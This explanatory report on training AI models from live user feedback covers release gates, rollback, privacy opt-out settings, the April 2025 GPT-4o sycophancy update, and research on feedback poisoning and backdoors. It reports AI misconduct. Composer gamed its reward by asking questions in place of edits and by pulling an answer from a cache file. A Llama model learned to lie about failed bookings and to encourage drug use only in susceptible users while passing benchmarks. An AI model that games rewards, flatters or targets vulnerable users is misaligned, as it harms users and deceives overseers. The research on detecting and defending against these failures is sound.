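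The other hack was harder to see. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. These are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the share.

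A hack like this can improve the metrics used in a release gate. Suppose Composer gets 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90% of its edits on the easy ones and 50% on the risky ones. They keep 82 of 100 edits, or 82%. If Composer asks a question instead of making each risky edit, they keep 72 of 80, or 90%. The share of edits kept rises, but users get ten fewer edits that they wanted. A release gate based on this share should therefore also include how often the model makes edits.

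Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because real users object to failures that a benchmark would miss, and each attempt becomes a bug report. This is true only of hacks that users notice. If a model games its reward by asking one more sensible question, a programmer has little reason to complain.

Simulated training has similar problems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the model tended to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, so the team added a reward to counter this. Composer 2.5 was supposed to work out a function's definition itself, but once recovered it from a leftover cache file. Cursor found that case with monitoring tools too.

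### How small losses accumulate

A gate can't demand proof that every update is better. Test results are noisy, and a worthwhile update may leave most measures unchanged, so developers usually tolerate a small apparent loss. If each update may lose a share $d$ of the quality of the version before it, then $n$ updates may lose

$$1 - (1-d)^n.$$

With $d$ = 1%, the gate would let through a total loss of 18% over $n$ = 20 updates in the worst case. Most updates should help, but Composer's cycle could produce 20 updates in about four days.

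Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this accumulation bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may need to be only almost as good as the last. They studied diagnostic software because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering letting manufacturers update it under a plan approved in advance.

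They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. In their simulations, an update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and improved at least one. Under this rule, performance can still decline over successive updates. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

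The researchers compared several approval rules. They chose the names Reset, Baseline, BAC ("bad approval count") and BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"). The table shows sensitivity averaged over 50 runs. The first two results columns give the final version's sensitivity, and the last gives the average over the whole period.

| Rule | Compares an update with | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise | Proposals improve quickly |
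|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | Nothing | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Nothing | not shown | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Reset lost about 7 points to bio-creep. Baseline prevented that, but it did badly when the software first improved and then got worse. It still compared each update with the original version, so it could approve one that lost most of the progress since. BAC and BABR avoided both problems by comparing each update with every version approved so far, but this slowed the approval of good updates, as the last column shows.

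BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals below a limit, which was 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each test uses some of this error budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. An update must pass a comparison with the oldest approved version, then with each later one in turn, and testing stops at the first failure. BABR adds to the budget whenever a version proves superior to the previous benchmark, and that version becomes the new benchmark. A manufacturer with a record of real improvements can then get further updates approved sooner.

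An assistant's developer could use a simpler form of the same idea by comparing each update with both the current version and a fixed reference version, and replacing the reference only after a proven improvement. If an update can be released with up to a 1% loss against the reference, 20 updates can still lose only about 1% in total, apart from errors in the tests. Live comparisons would require keeping a small share of users on the reference version, even when it is no longer the newest.

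These rules assume that the users and their needs stay much the same. In a simulation where the better version changed over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the first version. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They raise the possibility of a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

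*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) deals with changing conditions, which can make a model worse even if it isn't updated. The method weights cautious and optimistic approval strategies by their performance on recent data. It can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty, which limits the average damage if none of the available versions is good. But it needs the correct answer for every case it monitors. Tab comes closer to fitting this method than a chatbot does, since programmers accept or reject each suggestion and the model can abstain by showing nothing.

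### When one test set judges many updates

If a developer tests 20 useless updates, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same test set makes this worse, because the developer sees which changes raise the score and may fit the model to those particular questions.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) limits what the developer can learn by revealing only whether an update passed. Each result can still influence which update the developer proposes next. For 20 updates, the possible sequences of passes and failures lead to $2^{20} - 1$ potential tests, which is more than a million. Splitting a 5% error allowance equally among them would give each test a threshold of about 1 in 21 million, which hardly any good update could meet.

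Their procedures instead pass an approved update's share of the allowance on to later tests. They also account for how similar successive versions are, since two nearly identical models tend to pass or fail together. In the researchers' experiments, the procedures approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while still controlling the error rate.

Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months. If it ran its five-hour cycle without a break for three months, it would test about 430 checkpoints on the same suite. A/B tests largely avoid this reuse because each one uses new requests, but they expose users to any faults the offline tests missed.

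### Checking separate groups of users

Feng, Pennello and colleagues also warn that an average improvement can hide a loss for a minority of users. Suppose an update raises the success rate by 1 percentage point for 95% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%, perhaps those who write in Portuguese. The average rises by 0.45 points, so the update passes a gate that checks only the average.

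The developer can require each group to pass its own test, but a group with 5% of the traffic takes 20 times as long to provide the same amount of data as all the traffic together. The requirement can also block an update that is as good as the current model. If such an update has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. The developer could allow a larger loss in small groups, test for longer, or choose in advance the few groups where a loss would matter most.

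### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old checkpoint changes what the model does from then on, but it doesn't remove faulty code that programmers have already accepted or unsend an email. Memories that the faulty version wrote also stay in users' accounts unless the developer finds and deletes them. For example, if the faulty version stored "prefers short answers" by mistake, the restored version will still read it.

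The faulty version's conversations also remain in the logs. They are off-policy for the restored checkpoint, and a later training run may learn from them unless the developer excludes them. Feng notes that people's trust or distrust of a system changes how they use it, so the restored version may not get the same reactions as before. A programmer who has stopped trusting Composer may reject good edits, and those rejections would count against the model.

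A short release cycle also makes it harder to know which checkpoint to restore. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a bug in accepted code may not surface for a week. By then, a five-hour cycle could have produced more than 30 newer checkpoints, each trained partly on reactions to the one before. The developer needs a record of which checkpoint generated which code to find the last good version and to warn users who still have the faulty code in their projects.

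## How learning from users goes wrong

Training on users' reactions can go wrong even when the software works as intended. The assistant may learn to flatter people, to manipulate the few who reward it for that, or to repeat its own failures. People can also give false feedback on purpose. The best-known failure is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released it in April 2025 after offline tests, trials by experts and an A/B test, and withdrew it within days.

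### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's April update combined training changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

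A reward can lose influence without anybody changing it, because its effect depends on its share of the total. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while a new thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher and a new friendly-tone reward scores it 0.3 higher. If the developer adds just one of the new rewards at 30% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by 0.13 with the thumbs reward or 0.19 with the tone reward. If the developer adds both at 30% each, the primary reward keeps only 40%, and the flattering answer scores 0.08 higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, but they show how changes that pass tests separately can still fail when combined.

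The offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

The A/B test was also a weak check on this update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get a thumbs-up.

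Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to the news site The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the team responsible for the model's tone did call the update sycophantic, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often.

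The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was faster than restoring the old model but less effective, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

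The restored version also had problems. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" rather than only the latest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, weeks before the April update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Their investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. The April update was live for only a few days, so those cases aren't evidence of its effects, but they do show why restoring the previous version may not be enough.

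OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on trials, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

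### What changed after the rollback

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, whose results OpenAI called preliminary, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The scores on the fixed set may overstate the improvement, because a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only what that score penalizes.

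OpenAI still learns from users. GPT-5 has a router that sends each request to the fast model or the reasoning model, and OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness. This is easier to contain than training the assistant itself on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it changes which model answers without changing either model's weights.

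In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour and introduces tests for emotional reliance. The same month, the company brought back a warmer tone and selectable personalities because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, according to The Decoder.

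*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the prompt included the user's belief. OpenAI's other training may have prevented this effect, but the finding is a good reason to retest accuracy after any change of tone.

Independent evidence came later. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarizes an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. By then, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and faced at least 13 lawsuits over harm allegedly linked to it. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage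 unhealthy dependence.

ChatGPT still seems to mirror users' views to some extent. In a single informal trial for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then said the opposite in a new chat. The first reply began with partial agreement and the second with "Broadly, yes", though both then qualified the claim.

The evidence suggests that newer models are clearly less sycophantic than GPT-4o was. It is weaker evidence that the new approval process works, because better training alone could have produced these results. The results also don't show whether OpenAI would now delay a launch over a tester's misgivings if the metrics were good.

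Users still push models toward sycophancy. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the researchers also ran experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to apologize or repair a conflict by up to 28%. Participants preferred the sycophantic models anyway, so training on their thumbs-up ratings would have rewarded the answers that made them less willing to apologize.

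### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training causes sycophancy, using three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from every training stage. It measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with an opinion the user had stated, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows sycophancy after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, after preference training and in the final release.

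| Test | Model | Pretraining | Example answers | Preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
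| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, and it came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. Fine-tuning on example answers strongly affected how models gave personal advice, which suggests that many of the examples were themselves ingratiating.

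To check this, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponded to sycophancy, confirmed that shifting activations along it made the model more or less sycophantic, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The datasets that activated it most strongly all contained example answers rather than preferences. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the datasets caused the behaviour, but they argue that developers, who choose the examples, bear more responsibility than the people whose preferences get the blame.

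However, developers assembled these preference datasets rather than collecting clicks from a live chatbot, so the results don't rule out that thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour. Pretrained models also don't all start out sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) mentions that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

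Average sycophancy can also hide what preference training does. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 families of open models. Each model had to defend a verdict on a moral scenario while a user pushed back. Most families gave way to some extent before any fine-tuning, and later training raised or lowered the average. But the pattern of which questions a model gave way on formed mainly in the later stages, and the checkpoint after preference training predicted most of that pattern. A developer who compares only averages may therefore miss that a new version now gives way on medication instead of politics.

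### Manipulating the users who reward it

Flattery affects everyone who uses the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raised the more worrying possibility that a model could learn to harm only the people who reward it for harm. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they updated the model with KTO and collected ratings for the new version.

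The experiments covered four kinds of use, with 128,000 starting situations. Some users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. Others asked for a booking that always failed because of a software error only the model could see. A third group asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, and a fourth asked about politics.

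Within a few rounds, the model began to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted it to. In the booking test, users tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded, to ignore the error, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful.

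Most people wouldn't give a chatbot positive feedback for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their addictions, while giving everyone else good advice.

Suppose good advice earns 1 point from ordinary users and nothing from susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement earns the reverse. If a share $v$ of users is susceptible, giving everyone good advice earns an average of $1-v$, or 0.98 when $v$ is 2%. Giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.02. A model can earn 1 only by giving good advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to susceptible ones. This earns just 0.02 more than giving everyone good advice, but that was enough for the model to learn it in training.

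An ordinary test can easily miss behaviour that affects only a small share of users. If 2% of users are susceptible, 100 randomly chosen conversations have a 13% chance of including none of them. Public benchmarks are even more likely to miss the behaviour, because their prompts rarely contain the cues that trigger it. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends, so a behaviour that affected one user in a thousand would reach more than 900,000 people.

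Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This hardly reduced the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the benchmark scores. A developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

The other remedy was to use a judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the tests with personal problems and politics, the judge caught much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking test, the model stopped falsely claiming success but tried more often to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

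The model's written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said.

These results come from simulated users that the researchers designed to be exploitable, and the researchers concede that their test of harmful first-time choices was unrealistic. They did not run a trial with real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. A separate study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, used real people and found that preference training could make a model better at convincing them that wrong answers were right, but it did not examine targeting. Paid annotators are also harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

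OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction addresses part of the problem, since a user who misses a flight will eventually stop being pleased with the booking assistant. But much depends on how satisfaction is measured. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and the disputed GPT-4o update did well on return visits. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods get better at optimizing for distant rewards. They could not test this in their trials with conversations of up to ten turns because training was too unstable.

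A more direct countermeasure is to vary the user while keeping the request the same. The researchers compared the model's reasoning for two copies of the same person, one described as gullible and the other as independent. As a condition of release, a developer could run thousands of such pairs and check whether the advice changes in ways it shouldn't. The pairs would need to resemble the training conversations, which outside testers normally can't see.

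### When a model learns from its own failures

A developer can avoid rewarding flattery and still teach a model the wrong lessons. Kongsilp studied small models that trained every night on the day's work, in 127 simulated runs that lasted up to a year. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each attempted 30 tasks a day, most of them purchases in a simulated online shop, and a judge decided which attempts it would learn from. At night, the software trained a LoRA adapter on the accepted attempts and some from recent days.

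The judges received different information. One received the true outcome, which is seldom available in a real product. In other runs, the model reviewed its own attempts, with or without the user's comments. Kongsilp also built, and twice revised, a separate judge. This was a small model that received only the request and the user's reaction, and its weights stayed fixed during each run. The table shows average scores in the shop, out of 100, after 14 days. Without training, the model scored about 14.

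| Judge | Simulated user | Score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Reacts plainly | 63.2 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Reacts plainly | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Reacts plainly | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's comments | Reacts plainly | 23.1 |
| Separate judge, version 1 | Reacts plainly | 39.7 |
| Separate judge, version 2 | Polite, vague or blunt | 22.5 |
| Separate judge, version 3 | Polite, vague or blunt | 45.1 |

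Models improved quickly and then declined when they judged their own work. Five of them, which also received the user's comments, continued for a year. They would all have passed a test after one week. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, but it returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, did not prevent the decline.

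The second version of the separate judge failed more abruptly. In three of its five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night and never recovered. That night, each model had trained on one to three attempts in which it bought nothing and the customer thanked it warmly for trying, then left. The judge had marked these attempts as successes because the customer was polite. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the score with the best possible judge.

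The third version first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. It mistook polite complaints and users giving up for success only 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs were still doing well after two weeks. But the stricter judge accepted only about two lessons a day, a tenth of what the true outcome would have provided, and by day 60 the average had dropped to 14.7. Few of those lessons were failures, so bad feedback doesn't explain the decline, and Kongsilp doesn't know what does.

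Kongsilp's second benchmark was the customer-service test in which 80% of the lessons came from failed tasks that the simulated customers had thanked the model for. The separate judge had read the thanks correctly, but the customers couldn't see the database, so they couldn't tell that the tasks had failed. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Even when lessons were judged by the true outcome, the rate fell to 13%, because most of the successful lessons came from airline tasks. The model got somewhat better at those and much worse at telecom tasks, which it never practised.

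Across 97 of the 14-day shop runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a correlation of −0.81 with the final score. This overstates the effect somewhat, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, which raise the share of failures among its lessons. Without the runs judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. The first night gives a fairer comparison because all the models started at about the same level. Among the runs with the separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those had final scores of 3 or below. Of the 13 others, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned anything.

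The study is a preprint with simulated users and very small models, and most conditions had only three to five runs. The skill was also narrow. The model completed a purchase on 19% of the test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of training on the true outcome, but it didn't choose better products. A few examples could teach or destroy the habit of completing purchases. A large model trained on millions of reactions wouldn't lose that habit because one user thanked it for a failure, but its data could still contain the same share of failures that users gave thanks for.

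The remedies are to learn from a reaction only when the user could check the result, to add outcomes that software can verify, and to balance the lessons across tasks. For example, an airline could wait until its database shows the cancellation before counting a customer's thanks as positive feedback.

### How further training weakens safeguards

Further training can also erase a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20, removed most of its safeguards. Harmless data weakened the safeguards too, which is more relevant to learning from users. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from about one in 20 to nearly one in three.

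In later work, Qi and colleagues suggested that further training can weaken safeguards because safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, such as "I can't help with that". If further training makes the model more likely to start with "Sure", the rest of the answer often continues as if there had been no safety training. Penalizing changes to those first words during fine-tuning made the safeguards last longer.

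User feedback pushes in the same direction, as hearts did in Meta's chatbot and complaints did in WildReward. A fix may not last if the developer keeps training on such reactions.

A developer can mix examples of proper refusals into each update, but Williams and colleagues' results show that this can improve the test score more than the behaviour. The developer should therefore also test refusals in realistic conversations and include these tests in the comparison with a fixed reference version. The developer can also add a separate safety filter that checks requests and answers. Because the filter never trains on users' reactions, it still works as before if feedback weakens the assistant's refusals.

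### Tay, BlenderBot 3 and deliberate false feedback

Users can also poison a model by giving false feedback on purpose to change what it learns. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay is an imperfect example of poisoned training, since in many of the worst posts it was repeating what people had told it to repeat. But it made developers wary of letting the public change a bot directly.

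Meta was more cautious with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to the American public in August 2022. Visitors could rate each message and say what was wrong with it, and Meta saved the ratings for later training instead of updating the bot immediately. Within days, journalists were quoting the bot's antisemitic conspiracy theories and its insults about Mark Zuckerberg. The bot hadn't yet learned from any ratings, so poisoned ratings weren't the cause. Delaying the training kept the public from retraining the bot, but didn't correct what it had already learned elsewhere.

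Meta's researchers also studied how to learn from a mix of helpful users and trolls. They compared methods for detecting suspicious messages with methods for detecting suspicious users. Detecting suspicious users generally worked better, because someone who lies about one answer tends to lie about others, and a pattern across many ratings is easier to recognize than a single false rating.

Almog Hilel, Leshem Choshen and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single attacker could change what a model told all its other users, only by writing prompts and rating the answers. After training on this feedback, models repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote code with security flaws. The experiments used research models, so they don't show whether the attack would get past a large company's filters.

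Estimates of how much false feedback an attack needs vary with the training method. In 2024, Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and colleagues found that corrupting 0.5% of the preference data could be enough to make a model trained with DPO behave harmfully, compared with about 4% for PPO. In a set of 20,000 examples, 0.5% is 100. However, their attacker could choose the most influential examples to corrupt, which an ordinary user can't do.

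The risk may also depend more on the number of false ratings than on their percentage. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models were trained on over 20 times as much text. The study covered only pretraining documents and a fairly harmless effect, and ratings may behave differently. But it is a reason not to assume that a few hundred false ratings will have no effect among millions of honest ones.

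An attack can leave a model that behaves normally except when it meets a certain cue. Williams and colleagues observed much the same behaviour in experiments where the cue was a gullible user and nobody had planted it. A developer who finds such behaviour may therefore be unable to tell from the model alone whether somebody attacked it.

### Defences against false feedback

A developer can give more weight to people whose past ratings were reliable. If a user's judgments are right with probability $p$, and users make their mistakes independently, the best weight for that user in a vote between two answers is

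$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A user who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five users like the second. A user who clicks at random is right half the time and gets a weight of zero.

To estimate $p$, the developer needs questions with known answers, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. An attacker can build a good record on those and then lie about one company or politician. The method also doesn't suit matters of taste. If most people like short answers, a user who sincerely likes long ones will look unreliable, and the weights will discount that user's feedback without stopping any attack.

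Rate limits restrict how much one person can contribute. Suppose 100,000 people each leave one rating and an attacker leaves 5,000, which is 4.8% of the total. With a limit of five ratings per account, the attacker's share drops to 0.005%. But an attacker with 1,000 fake accounts can still submit all 5,000, so the limit works only as well as the checks on who can open an account. Rate limits also protect popular subjects better than obscure ones. If a small firm's product has only 40 honest ratings, five false ones make up 11% of the total.

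Outlier checks flag patterns that honest users rarely produce, such as hundreds of new accounts praising the same unusual claim on the same afternoon. A developer can train with and without the suspicious ratings and compare the resulting checkpoints. But honest users can also act all at once. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, many people complained over a single weekend, and a crude filter might have discarded their complaints as a coordinated campaign. A person should review unusual bursts before the software deletes them.

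A separate judge that doesn't train on users' feedback prevents an attacker from corrupting both the assistant and its checker. In Kongsilp's first test of such a judge, its accuracy on recorded reactions was 82.6% at the start and 82.8% after two weeks, while the model it judged kept changing. But he didn't test it against deliberately false feedback, and the judge wasn't given the assistant's answers, so anybody who wrote "Perfect, exactly what I needed" under a harmful answer would probably have fooled it.

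A judge that reads the answer as well as the rating, like the one Williams and colleagues used, can reject open encouragement of drug use even when the rating is high. It is less likely to catch a plausible false claim about a little-known company, because it can't check the claim without outside information. A judge that never changes will also become outdated, as Reflection AI found when its annotators began to prefer more focused answers. The developer can periodically retrain the judge on new labels from paid reviewers, keep users' ratings out of that training, and test the new judge on known attacks before using it to choose lessons for the assistant.

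## Settings that turn learning on and off

A developer needs permission to use a conversation before it can filter the feedback for lies or flattery. That permission usually comes from a setting that many users have never opened. Opting out keeps a user's own conversations out of training but doesn't freeze the assistant. It continues to learn from users who haven't opted out, and everyone gets the resulting model, including those who have.

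### Who controls the switch

Users with personal accounts have an account-wide switch. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Turning it off applies on both web and mobile, but people who use ChatGPT without signing in have to turn it off in each browser. A parent may control the switch for a linked teenager's account.

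This switch does not cover all activity. Voice mode has its own control, and so does the extra material that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can collect from a programmer's working environment. Even when the main switch is off, OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak Blue, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, which it says helps strengthen safeguards against misuse.

Temporary chats let users exclude a single conversation from learning. ChatGPT doesn't list these chats in the user's history or create memories from them, and OpenAI doesn't train on them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat, and OpenAI may train on it if the main training switch is on. Claude has a similar feature called Incognito, and Anthropic doesn't train on those chats even when the user allows training on others.

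Business contracts reverse the default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from its API (the interface that other companies' software uses), unless the customer agrees. An organisation can choose to share its feedback, test data or API traffic with OpenAI, either for individual projects or for the whole organisation. Administrators may also control how long conversations are kept. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* says Gemini administrators can have activity deleted after 3, 18 or 36 months, or turn history off.

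Paying for a personal subscription doesn't turn training off by default. If a lawyer pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT Plus account, OpenAI may train on it unless the lawyer has opted out. OpenAI needs the firm to opt in before it can train on the same contract pasted into the firm's Business account.

### Six assistants compared

The table shows the settings for personal accounts in late 2026, and how each company treats business accounts. The details for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come mainly from the companies' help pages. Those for Copilot, Grok and Meta AI are less certain and come from Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study that compared six developers' policies as of May 2025. "Not stated" means neither source gives the answer.

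| Assistant | Training by default | How to opt out | Storage with training on | Storage with training off | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | The same | No training by default |
| Claude | On | Settings, Privacy, "Help improve our AI models" | Up to five years | 30 days | Separate commercial terms |
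| Gemini | On for adults before the November change; reportedly off under the new settings | Settings, History, leave the box for chat content empty | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | As the user chooses if History is on; about two months if it is off | Separate terms; the administrator controls history |
| Copilot | On for text, off for voice | Profile, Settings, Privacy, "Training on conversation activity" | Not indefinite, but no period stated | Not stated | Not stated |
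| Grok | On, including for the user's public posts on X | On X, Privacy and safety, "Grok & Third-Party Collaborators" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta AI | On | No opt-out in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU | No fixed limit | Not stated | Not stated |

King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude enterprise customers' data from training, but OpenAI is their only example. The storage periods apply to the text of a conversation, and a model trained on that text can retain information from it after the developer deletes the text.

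### What each setting leaves running

Training, history and memory are easy to confuse because all three involve keeping what the user wrote. The table uses the example of someone asking ChatGPT to plan meals after a diabetes diagnosis, and shows how each action affects that conversation or similar ones.

| Action in ChatGPT | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off training | Training on new chats | History, memory and safety review |
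| Turn off memory | Personalised answers based on what ChatGPT remembers | Training, history and some safety features that use earlier context |
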